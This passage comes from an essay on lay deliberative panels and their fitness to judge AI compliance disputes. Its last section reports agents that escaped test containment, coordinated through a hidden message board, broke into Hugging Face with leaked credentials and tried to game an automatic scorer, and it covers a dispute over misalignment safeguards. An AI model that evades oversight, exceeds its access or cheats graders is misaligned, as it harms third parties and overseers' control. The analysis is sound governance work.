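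The citizens' choice of experts is also limited to the committee's list. Blok argues that laypeople can open an established body of expertise to question only if they hear from experts who reject its assumptions. If the committee leaves the best critics off the list, the citizens may never learn about them.

### Two panels on genetically modified plants

Britain tried the format in November 1994 with a conference on plant biotechnology. The Science Museum organised it with the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC), which funds research in the field. The Open University's *Consensus conference on plant biotechnology* says that more than 400 people answered newspaper advertisements and that a steering committee chose 16. The Open University's *Consensus conferences* lists a road sweeper, an airline pilot, a retired engineer and a school student among them.

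After two weekends of preparation, the panel had seven questions, including what impact plant biotechnology could have on consumers, what moral problems it raised, and what the prospects were for regulating it effectively. Times Higher Education reported that the panel discussed them over three days with experts from the BBSRC, the seed company Zeneca, Greenpeace and the committee that controlled the release of altered organisms. The citizens then wrote eight pages "without outside intervention".

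The Open University describes the report as informative but rather bland, and blames the need for consensus. Sixteen people can agree by leaving out whatever a few of them reject. This does little harm in a report on policy, but in a compliance dispute the panel would probably have to decide the point that divides it.

Fourteen Danes considered genetically modified food from March 12 to 15, 1999, and gave their conclusions in an eleven-page report, the Danish Board of Technology's *Final document of the Consensus Conference on Genetically-Modified Foods* (1999). They thought that such foods offered few or no direct advantages at the time but might offer some later. They did not want a ban, but they asked for strict risk assessment, effective inspection, full information for consumers, and measures to prevent monopolies and give developing countries access to the plants. They also wanted more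 public money for research, so that the authorities licensing and inspecting the foods would know as much as the manufacturers.

The request for research money is a good example of what laypeople can contribute. People don't need to know genetics to ask whether the inspector understands the product as well as the company does, and the same question applies to AI regulators. But these recommendations mainly addressed how to control the risks, not how large they were.

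A Norwegian panel on the same subject explained that it had questioned experts to gather information, and that its report would not necessarily answer each question directly (*GMO Consensus Conference*). The Woburn jurors, who had to write something next to every question, would have welcomed that freedom. But it also allows a panel to skip the hardest question without explaining why.

These reports were not binding. The Open University credits the Danish conferences with "unequivocal effects" on policy, citing cases in which parliament adopted a panel's advice not to fund a technology. Heierbacher adds that a conference contributed to a 1992 ban on compulsory blood tests for job applicants. But she also cites a survey in which only 13% of the Danish members of parliament who knew about the conferences thought they sometimes led to parliamentary debates or initiatives.

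### What participants learned

Most of the evidence that citizens learn from these events comes from asking them. The first American consensus conference took place near Boston in April 1997, when 15 local residents discussed telecommunications and democracy. Guston's students interviewed 14 of them seven to nine months later. Nine said they had learned "a lot" or "some" about telecommunications, and only one, a self-described "geek", reported learning nothing. People who have given up seven days for a project may well overstate how much they learned from it.

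The National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008 was a stronger test, because its organisers gave participants the same quiz before and after. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008), in *National Citizens' Technology Forum*, report that 74 people took part at six universities across the United States. Their subject was the use of nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities, for instance with implants that link a brain to a computer. They read a 61-page briefing, met for two weekends and joined nine two-hour online sessions, for $500 each. Cobb (2011), in *Creating informed public opinion*, gives the results:

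| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average correct answers out of six | 3.97 | 5.27 |
| Average score allowing for confidence (−6 to 12) | 3.72 | 8.96 |
| Thought the benefits exceeded the risks | 23% | 46% |
| Thought the risks exceeded the benefits | 6% | 28% |
| Had no opinion on risks and benefits | 55% | 3% |

This is a much bigger gain than deliberation produced in the Wilmington mock trial, but the two gains measure different things. The Wilmington jurors had already seen the evidence when they took the first quiz, so their gain came from discussion alone, while the forum's gain includes everything people learned in a month from reading, experts and each other. The forum also had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much people would have learned from the briefing alone.

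The quiz mostly tested vocabulary, such as the meanings of "nanotechnology" and "transhumanist", and did not test whether people could tell a sound study from a flawed one.

The confidence score gave two points for a correct answer that the person was very sure of, nothing for a correct guess, and minus one for a confident mistake. The average rose sharply to 8.96, but people averaging 5.27 correct answers out of six would have scored about 9.8 if they had been very sure of every answer, including the wrong ones. The rise therefore doesn't show that participants had learned which of their answers to doubt.

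Cobb also found that quiz scores did not explain people's opinions or how those opinions changed. He thinks this is most likely because the facts in the quiz had little bearing on the opinions. That is plausible for opinions on whether people should have brain implants, which depend largely on values. The same disconnect would be alarming in a jury, whose verdict is supposed to follow from the facts.

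### Pressure from the group and from the organisers

Groups sometimes move further towards whatever most of their members thought at the start, because those in the minority give in. Cobb looked for this at the six sites on three questions: whether the benefits exceeded the risks, how worried people were and how hopeful they were. The average moved in the predicted direction in six of the 18 comparisons, and none of those six shifts was statistically significant. In the final questionnaire, 81% of participants endorsed almost every major point in their group's report, and only 3% objected to many of them.

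Hamlett and colleagues conclude that such pressures "were not present", which is too strong. Six to 14 people answered each question at each site, so the test could detect only a large effect. Someone who had given in and then come to believe the group's view would also have reported no disagreement. Cobb more cautiously warns that people may have felt little pressure because few had strong opinions about an unfamiliar subject. A panel judging a well-known AI company would probably include more people with strong opinions.

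On the Boston panel, by contrast, five of the 14 people interviewed were dissatisfied with the report that was supposed to represent them all. One complained that "we were rushing in the end", which is predictable when tired people have to agree by a deadline.

The organisers had many opportunities to influence these events:

- In Boston, six of the 12 members of the steering committee also testified as experts. One was Richard Sclove, a leading advocate of consensus conferences, whose article praising them went to potential recruits.
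- In 2008, three of the five experts in the online sessions worked at universities that were hosting the forum. Participants were also more liberal than the country, and only 9% were Republicans.
- In Britain, the BBSRC helped to organise the conference, paid for it and supplied one of the experts. The Independent reported that the panel's first briefings came from industry and from academic groups working on plant genetic engineering.

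It is harder to show that any of this changed a result. Business supplied seven of the 16 experts in Boston, more than any other sector, yet the panel asked telecommunications companies to give up part of their profits to widen access. A Boston Globe columnist thought the panel's report leaned to the left. To measure the organisers' influence, somebody would have to run the same conference twice with different experts.

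The 2008 forum ran six panels at once, and all six were concerned about whether regulation would be effective. But the panels had read the same briefing and talked to each other online, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent panels would have been. Goldman discounts experts who copy one another for the same reason.

### Judging a method and settling a number

Consensus conferences seem to be good at exposing questions that experts would rather not discuss. In May 2003 the Danish Board asked a panel about environmental economics, which puts a price on things like clean air so that governments can weigh the costs and benefits of a policy. Blok watched the public sessions, where other experts challenged the value judgements built into the economists' methods, and concluded that the economists defended their methods poorly because they did not reflect on those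 judgements.

Blok had no access to the panel's private discussions, so he inferred its reasons largely from the report. He also belongs to a school of sociology that treats scientific knowledge as open to dispute, so he may have been inclined to welcome the outcome. Still, the case closely parallels a dispute over AI testing, because the panel was examining a method of measurement. It had to judge whether the method should be used in policy, not whether the economists had calculated a particular price correctly. A similar panel could sensibly judge whether a hacking score obtained without ordinary tools is a good enough basis for releasing a model. It could not find out whether the state's 60% figure was accurate unless somebody reran the test.

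The Boston conference shows what can happen when nobody asks a panel to settle a disputed fact. After the experts' testimony, one member of the steering committee was convinced that there was no evidence that computers in schools improved learning, and was dismayed that the panel still wanted them in every school. Guston points out that the citizens may have wanted computers for other reasons, or applied a different standard of evidence. Nobody can tell from their recommendation, because they could make it without saying whether they accepted the claim.

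The panel also had less chance to test the claim than a Danish one would have. The organisers could not afford to keep all the experts until the end, so they dropped the session in which the citizens question them together. Sclove regretted the omission in *Telecommunications and the future of democracy*, because the session lets citizens "play off expert witnesses against one another".

### Panels on AI

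Several groups have recently considered AI in formats close to the Danish one. In Ireland, IPPOSI, which brings together patient groups, scientists and industry, organised a citizens' jury on AI in health care. Its 24 members, chosen to represent the population, met from September to December 2024. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that they made 25 recommendations, including strong legislation and regulation, and believed AI should always work alongside humans.

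EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports 20 proposals from an assembly of 40 people held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, along with a survey of 734 residents. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) lists recommendations that a group agreed by consensus after five weeks of study, including laws to stop data centres from taking water and energy that communities need.

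Like the Cambridge board, these groups proposed rules. Their conclusions could still matter in court where a legal test depends on what ordinary people expect, as Florida's consumer-expectations test did in the Tesla case. A lawyer might cite the Irish jury as evidence that patients expect a human to check what a medical AI recommends. The other side could fairly reply that people who have studied AI for three months are no longer ordinary consumers.

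## Citizens' assemblies and Oregon's review of ballot measures

A consensus conference can leave out whatever its members can't agree on. Panels of voters in Oregon have had a job closer to a juror's, deciding which of two rival campaigns' claims other people should believe. Oregonians vote directly on some proposed laws, and in 2009 the state legislature created the Citizens' Initiative Review to give them a source of information besides campaign advertising.

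Each panel studies one ballot measure. Healthy Democracy, a non-profit, picks 20 to 24 registered voters by lottery and, as the online magazine Communication Currents explains, matches them to the electorate by age, ethnicity, education, party and where they live. The panel spends four or five days on the measure, then writes a one-page statement with key findings and arguments for and against. Oregon prints the statement in the official pamphlet that goes to every household with a registered voter.

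### How a panel sorts the claims

Gastil, Knobloch and Richards (2015), in *Empowering Voters through Better Information*, evaluated nine panels that met between 2010 and 2014, including trial runs in Colorado and Phoenix. By 2014 the procedure went roughly like this:

1. The two campaigns supply a list of factual claims and arguments.
2. The panel looks for claims that contradict each other and turns the contradictions into questions.
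3. Advocates from both sides sit together and answer, in sessions on why the measure is on the ballot, what it contains and what it would do. They can challenge each other on the spot.
4. In small groups, the members edit the claims and sort them by strength and reliability.
5. The whole panel votes on the claims, and the ten best become the basis of the key findings.
6. Chance decides who drafts the arguments for the measure and who drafts those against. Each group then comments on the other's draft.

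Pairing the claims quickly shows what the two sides dispute, much as Mazur's list did for the scientists who disagreed about power lines. Drawing lots to decide who drafted for each side also seems to have helped. In earlier years, members wrote for the side they supported. Gastil and colleagues thought that members who drew lots cared more about what voters needed to know and less about winning.

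The procedure had a serious flaw, though, because panels often voted on claims before they could edit them. An important point could be dropped because the claim contained a wrong statistic or slanted wording. And since the campaigns wrote the first list of claims, members had little time to add anything that neither campaign wanted to raise.

The 2014 panels also mostly went without neutral background witnesses, because finding them cost money and the campaigns sometimes disputed their neutrality. In 2010 and 2012, these witnesses had confirmed or debunked the advocates' claims, or explained that nobody could predict an effect precisely. Given a choice between a background witness and more time with the advocates, those earlier panels always chose the witness.

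### The errors that got through

Gastil and colleagues checked each sentence of the nine statements against the text of the measure, the evidence the panel had heard, and publicly available facts and law. On average, 98% of the sentences passed, and five statements had no faults.

One error concerned a 2012 measure to allow private casinos. The panel told voters that 25 cents of every dollar of casino revenue would go to the state lottery. The measure gave 25 cents to the state, but only 80% of that, or 20 cents, to the lottery. Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation Report on the 2012 Citizens' Initiative Reviews*, had found "no obvious factual errors" in this statement, so researchers who study these panels also missed the mistake at first. In 2014, a panel wrongly told voters that a measure on genetically modified food would require labels on *unmodified* food. Another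 panel warned that a local ban on modified crops would let anyone file a "frivolous" lawsuit against a farmer, although Oregon law makes people who lose baseless suits pay the other side's legal fees.

All three errors were about what a measure said, which is easier for an evaluator to check than claims about the world. The 2010 statement on mandatory prison sentences, reprinted in the Citizens' Initiative Review's *CIR Statements 2010 2018* (2021), scored 100% and includes the argument that longer sentences have "little or no effect" as a deterrent. But a panel can summarize the research on deterrence fairly without being able to tell whether the research is any good. The 98% therefore seems to measure how faithfully the panels reported what they had read and heard. A jury needs that skill to work out what a safety framework requires and what a company did, but the skill isn't enough to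 judge whether a test was sound.

The evaluators were not fully independent. They wrote the 2015 report for the Democracy Fund, a foundation that had paid Healthy Democracy to run more reviews. But they published the faults they found in detail, so this connection is probably only a small reason to doubt the accuracy figures.

### One question, two panels

In 2014, Healthy Democracy ran citizens' panels in Oregon and Colorado on ballot measures to label genetically modified food. Some of the same advocates gave much the same presentations in both states. The Oregon panel opposed its state's measure by 11 votes to 9, while the Colorado panel supported its measure by the same margin.

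Two people changing sides would have reversed either result. If the public were evenly divided, a random panel of 20 would split 11 to 9 or wider about four times in five, so a margin that narrow is almost no evidence of which answer is better. This is a reason to require juries to reach unanimity or a large majority, even though some will then fail to agree.

In Oregon, the staff changed the agenda as they went along, members often didn't know what a vote was for, and the panel had to stay late to finish. Only half its members said they had definitely learned enough to make a good decision, compared with 85% in Colorado. Oregon's statement was the least accurate of the nine, while Colorado's had no errors. This comparison covers only two panels, but it suggests that the quality of the staff can matter as much as the difficulty of the science.

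### What voters learned from the statements

To find out whether the statements helped anyone else, Gastil and colleagues gave voters true-or-false questions about the measures. These are the results for 2014:

| Measure | Panel's vote | Sentences without fault | Correct answers, control group | Correct answers, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on modified crops, Jackson County, Oregon | 14–6 for | 97.5% | 50% | 65% |
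| Open primaries, Oregon | 14–5 against | 100% | 36% | 44% |
| Food labels, Oregon | 11–9 against | 91.3% | 39% | 56% |
| Food labels, Colorado | 11–9 for | 100% | 36% | 50% |
| City pensions, Phoenix | 11–8 against | 96.9% | 34% | 44% |

Reading a statement was associated with a gain of about 13 percentage points, after adjusting for age, education and other differences. The gap between voters with the least and the most schooling was about 9 points.

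The gain is probably smaller than that. The researchers randomly assigned people to see a statement or not, but counted as readers only those who spent at least 30 seconds on the page. That was 309 of the 630 people who received a statement in the Oregon online experiment, and 104 of 278 in Colorado. The control groups included people who would have skipped the page, so the comparison is partly between careful people and everyone. In Phoenix, people chose for themselves whether to read the statement, so readers there may also have differed from non-readers.

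Even careful readers learned some things better than others. The statement on the Oregon food-label measure made people more willing to accept true claims, but it mostly moved them from believing false claims to being unsure about them. The order of the arguments also mattered. When the arguments against the Jackson County measure came second, 63% of readers called them weak, and when they came first, 61% called them strong. Order may also affect jurors, since the side that brings the case always goes first in a trial.

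Voters did not always follow the panels. In 2010 a panel opposed the measure on mandatory sentences by 21 votes to 3, but voters passed it with 57% of the vote.

### The French climate convention

Oregon's panels reviewed laws that other people had written. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron asked a much larger group, 150 French citizens chosen by lottery, to write proposals themselves. The Citizens' Convention for Climate had to work out how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030 in a socially just way. It met for seven long weekends and produced 149 proposals. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of assemblies, says France has since implemented more than 60% of them, but that figure depends heavily on whether proposals that the government weakened still count.

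Macron immediately rejected three proposals for political reasons: a tax on large dividends, a lower speed limit on motorways, and new wording for the preamble to the constitution. The proposed crime of "ecocide" came closer to failing on technical grounds. Ministers argued that the citizens' definition was too vague for criminal law and replaced the crime with a lesser offence.

That happened even though a committee of lawyers had helped the citizens with the drafting. A standing group of specialists also advised them throughout, so it is hard to tell which ideas were the citizens' own. The clearest sign of their independence is that they did not propose a higher carbon tax, which many economists favour. A planned rise in fuel tax had set off the "yellow vest" protests a year earlier. Whether omitting the tax was good judgement depends on how much weight one gives to fairness and public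 consent, which is the kind of question Macron had put to them.

### What organisers have asked citizens about AI

Two British citizens' juries in 2019 were among the earliest on AI. Britain's data-protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research, wanted to know when people would accept an accurate AI system that could not explain its decisions. Juries of 18 people in Coventry and Manchester spent five days on four examples. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, but were more likely to want explanations for shortlisting job applicants and helping to decide how to deal with offenders. Experts could not have settled this question for them, because the answer depends on what people think they are owed.

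Most forums in 2025 and 2026 have asked participants for the same kind of judgement. In October 2025 Stanford University researchers held a deliberative poll, in which a sample of the public answers a questionnaire, discusses the subject, questions experts and answers again. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered the proposals in Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. Unlike the 2008 nanotechnology forum, the poll had control groups, so the researchers could compare participants with people who did not take part.

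A month later the same lab, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, ran a forum for Meta and other companies, including Microsoft and PayPal. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the guiding questions for the 503 participants in India and the United States: how people should use AI agents, and where users see the most value in them. These are reasonable questions for product designers, but a critic of the companies would have started with different ones. The lab expected more companies to join a second round in 2026.

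Claudia Chwalisz, who founded DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, has made that complaint about AI companies' public consultations in general. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* reports her objections that the companies choose the questions, don't have to follow the answers, and in some consultations filter out people who know nothing about AI; courts would lose many jurors if they filtered people the same way.

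The Swiss assembly of November 2025 was free to choose its issues and write proposals about them. The EPFL AI Center reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses, 734 people answered a survey, and 177 of them were willing and able to give up four days. These volunteers were better educated than the other respondents and included fewer people on the right. The organisers corrected for some of this when they drew the final 40. Courts have less of this problem because they can order people to attend, though they excuse many.

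The host was also a centre for AI research, which may have influenced the citizens' proposal for long-term research funding. They may well have reached that view without the host's influence, since 57% of the people surveyed beforehand trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. Repeating the assembly with a different host would help show whether the host made a difference.

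More assemblies are likely. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) welcomes an Irish parliamentary committee's recommendation to hold one, and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent one in Britain. Organisers don't seem to plan on testing members before letting them vote, and courts don't test jurors either. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Baobao Zhang, who was preparing an American public assembly on AI risk, said surveys would measure what members had learned but nobody would have to pass one.

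None of these forums had to decide whether a particular company had broken a particular promise.

### Setting values and diagnosing incidents

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that they shouldn't try to do all of that work. Xiyue is an admirer of assemblies, so this is not the usual complaint that ordinary people are ignorant. The essay separates four jobs:

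- Assemblies are very good at setting values, such as how much risk a society will accept and for what.
- They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident.
- They are too slow to choose the response to an emergency, but they can set limits in advance on what officials may do.
- They are well placed to review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately.

Xiyue gives three reasons for not having assemblies diagnose incidents. Incidents need quick analysis, but assemblies take weeks or months. The work is highly specialised. Members might also need to see information that would be dangerous if it spread.

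These reasons are not equally strong in a compliance dispute. Speed matters during an attack, but a dispute over who broke an obligation usually comes much later. The Miami jury considered Tesla's Autopilot six years after the crash. Secrecy is a bigger difficulty, because a court can hear dangerous details in private and it's harder to see how a public assembly of 40 volunteers could. The strongest reason is that the work is specialised. Most jurors in the mock trials missed planted flaws much simpler than anything in a dispute about AI testing.

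Supporters of assemblies have mostly replied to the point about speed. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that randomly selected panels can reconvene quickly and that several can work in parallel. Other supporters, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), count more than 1,000 assemblies and similar forums worldwide in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, but still call them slow and expensive. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, a leading advocate of assemblies, also concedes that speed is a problem. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she proposes starting with a worldwide online consultation through the AI companies' own chatbots, following it with live online deliberation, and holding assemblies in person as time allows. In September 2026, Landemore (2026) went further in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposing that a citizens' assembly independent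 of companies and governments set the pace of AI development.

But all of this is about what people want from AI, which Xiyue would already let an assembly decide. Chwalisz makes nearly the same distinction when she says that experts can tell us what is possible and public deliberation can tell us what is desirable.

Chwalisz makes a more damaging point when she observes that a handful of private companies hold most of the expertise needed to oversee AI. If only specialists may diagnose an incident, and most of them work for the company under suspicion, then the company largely controls the diagnosis. The review that Xiyue gives to citizens would then rely on the company's version of events. This reply is stronger than the one about speed because it holds however much time a panel has.

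This doesn't mean citizens should do the diagnosis themselves. In the hacking case, an assembly could have decided years earlier that a developer must test its models with the tools an ordinary attacker would have, which would have left the two sides much less to argue about. After the attack, someone competent would still have to rerun the exercises. A second panel could then judge whether the developer had done enough.

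Xiyue's division would be of little use to that panel unless the panel had some control over the middle step. It would need to know who reran the test, who paid them and what the company let them see, and it would need the power to send the work back. Members could ask these questions without technical training. They could also refuse to judge the developer's conduct if the only account of the incident came from the developer.

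## OpenAI's disputed compliance in California

Two California disputes from 2026 raise nearly the same questions as the invented hacking case. In February a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released a coding model without safeguards that its own safety framework required. In November the state sued OpenAI because its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into another company's computers. No court has ruled on either dispute, but OpenAI, its critics and outside investigators have published enough to show what a lay panel would have to work through.

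### A law that holds companies to their own words

California's AI safety law, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, after the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), SB 53 requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to share their assessments of catastrophic risk. It also creates a way to report serious incidents and protects whistleblowers.

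A developer has to follow the framework it publishes. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, explains that the framework must set out how the company will prevent catastrophes, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also bans misleading statements about compliance. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow the framework, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. During drafting, the Legislature cut that maximum from $10 million and exempted statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption covers misleading statements, so good faith would not obviously excuse a company that broke its framework.

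SB 53 does not specify how safe a model has to be. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) mention developers "taking due care", but the duties that carry penalties are to publish promises and keep them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group behind the February allegation, says the law basically tells a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. So a developer that promises little, or writes vaguely, has less to violate.

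This means a lay panel can work out what the obligation requires by reading the company's own document. The question of whether the company did enough also becomes narrower, because a company that keeps a weak promise still complies. There may first be disagreement over which document counts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion, but the February dispute is about a different document.

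Outsiders see only part of the evidence. The California Legislature exempted from public-records requests both reports of critical safety incidents and reports on the catastrophic risks of models that a company uses internally. The attorney general, who enforces the law, can subpoena documents, but a watchdog group has to rely on what the company chooses to publish.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

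OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out levels for how dangerous a model's abilities are, and the company's promise not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software released on February 5, 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A model at that level can remove the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale, for instance by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

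OpenAI's framework also called for safeguards against misalignment when the company uses a High model widely inside its own business. A misaligned model works against its developers, for example by deceiving them or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, Johnston's group, alleged that OpenAI had no such safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53.

The dispute over what the framework required is mostly about whether it contained an unwritten condition. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that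 the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

A panel would read the framework and hear from the people who wrote it. Experts could explain why autonomy matters, and OpenAI's reasoning here is sensible, because a model that can hack but loses track of a long task would struggle to sabotage its developer. That explains why a careful author might have included an autonomy condition, but it isn't evidence that the framework contains one. OpenAI also conceded that its wording could give the impression that the safeguards applied to any model rated High in cybersecurity, as critics read it. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the side that drafted it, and a panel might reasonably do the same with a safety promise that OpenAI wrote alone.

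OpenAI's actions seem to be less disputed. It had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but only asynchronously, meaning that it reviewed activity afterwards and could not stop it. OpenAI acknowledged that this protection was not adequate for the formal report on internal risks that its framework requires. So if the critics are right about the wording, the company would have trouble showing that it still complied.

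OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. A panel would want to know who realised this, when, and whether the release date was already fixed. The note in the safety report is a belated clarification if staff had always understood the condition to be there, but an excuse if somebody noticed in January that the safeguards were missing and then looked for another reading. Internal messages would probably show which of these happened.

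The technical evidence is harder to judge, but it contains an inconsistency that people can spot without technical training. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold. The model had passed all three of the company's sets of hacking tests, but OpenAI considers passing them necessary, not sufficient. Irregular, an outside laboratory, found that the model solved none of its harder multi-stage challenges. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

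The company admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, including a public benchmark called TerminalBench. Because neither these substitutes nor its internal experts provided evidence of the ability, it proceeded as if the model lacked it. The company had treated uncertainty about hacking as a reason for caution, but it treated uncertainty about autonomy as a reason for release. A lawyer for the state would surely point out the contrast between the two passages.

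The state could also quote OpenAI's statements in the same document that the hacking results were "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy" and that a US government tester had watched the model make progress on difficult problems after tens of hours. The Midas Project adds that OpenAI's previous model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI could fairly answer that working for hours on an assigned task is different from planning and concealing an escape. Specialists would have to judge whether the difference is large enough to matter, and they may well disagree because there was no agreed test.

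A panel might agree with the Midas Project that OpenAI should have fixed its wording before the release and still have to find that the company complied. If the framework contained the condition and the model lacked the autonomy, OpenAI did what it promised. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has announced no finding on the allegation.

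### The break-in at Hugging Face

Five months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an organisation that tests advanced AI systems. Together with OpenAI's statements, it gives roughly this sequence:

- On June 26, 2026, a model gained administrator access to Artifactory, the internal store from which OpenAI's agents installed software. This date comes from OpenAI.
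- On July 7 and 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone.
- On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible exercise started a message board by creating folders in Artifactory that other agents could see.
- On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board.
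- On July 11, agents began running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 took part in the attack.
- On July 13, Hugging Face cut them off.
- On July 21, OpenAI announced what had happened.

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate containment. It claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair-competition law and that its conduct is a public nuisance. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

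These obligations are much looser than the one in the February dispute, which involved interpreting a single sentence in a framework. Here the state has to show that a business practice was unfair, unlawful or deceptive, and a panel would start with what OpenAI had told people. According to the complaint, the company said that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computer environments. Lay people are well placed to judge how an ordinary reader would understand those claims. Most would probably assume that a sealed environment has no route to the internet and that somebody is watching it. The complaint's title page cites the unfair-competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. However, the unfair-competition law lets the state sue over practices that break other laws, so a breach of the framework could become part of the case.

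The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The difference is important because missing the signs would mean poor monitoring, while ignoring them would mean knowingly taking a risk. A panel could start with METR's report, which relays OpenAI's statement about June 26, eleven days before the exercises began, and notes that OpenAI has described agents using unauthorised message boards in training since May. But neither fact shows when a person at OpenAI noticed. OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it.

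OpenAI holds most of the documents that would answer this, as Tesla held its crash file, but letters from prosecutors show what they expect to find. In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen counterparts in other states told OpenAI to preserve everything about how it discovered the intrusion, any notes agents had left for later agents, and any complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards. They warned of penalties if it did not. A memo from an engineer asking for more human monitoring in June would help a jury more than any expert. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

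### Eighty incidents or twenty-seven

The most quotable allegation is that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents, so a jury could easily conclude that it hid the other 50 or so.

That may be right, but the two numbers do not prove it. An agent briefly reading a file it should not have opened and 700 agents attacking another company could each count as one loss of control. OpenAI may also have grouped several events into one public report, or reported only those that affected outsiders. The DNA experts in the Wilmington mock trial disagreed in the same way about what to count. A lay panel could judge which incidents the public should have heard about if it had a list of them all, with dates, what the agents did and who was affected. According to the complaint, OpenAI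 has refused to provide detailed information about all of them.

The penalty also depends on how a court counts violations. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted every user who saw a misleading statement, a million users would bring that to $2.5 billion. Which count applies is a legal question that evidence about AI would not settle. The order to change how the company tests its models may matter more than either sum.

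### What METR found and what it was not asked

METR's team found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of its exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents that were given one of these looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They had already worked out how to generate the correct answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. Most of the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the answers the agents already had would have passed.

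The fifteen attorneys general had written three weeks earlier that the intrusion was meant to steal an answer key. This was a reasonable inference from the early press coverage, but it appears to have been mostly wrong. The difference hardly matters for Hugging Face, but it matters more for whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, because a company that gives thousands of capable agents impossible tasks has more reason to expect cheating than one whose agents went looking for answers. The internal messages may also show whether anyone at OpenAI knew how many of the tasks were impossible.

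METR's report is the closest to neutral expert evidence in either dispute, and a panel should give it considerable weight on what the agents did. It would help far less in deciding whether OpenAI was at fault, because the seven questions that OpenAI and METR agreed on were about the agents' behaviour. They did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The state's case depends on questions close to these. A panel would need other specialists to say whether a competent security engineer would have noticed that a software store shared by every agent gave them a way to communicate.

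OpenAI has said publicly that the suit singles it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". It points to its technical report, an independent report, stronger safeguards and a new system for disclosing misbehaviour. Tesla defended itself similarly in Miami. The argument is relevant to what a careful company would have done, but it does not settle the matter, because a whole industry may lag behind in adopting available precautions. Judge Learned Hand held this in a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm because they carried no working radios. The state might need to show only that one rival laboratory tested its agents behind a better barrier.

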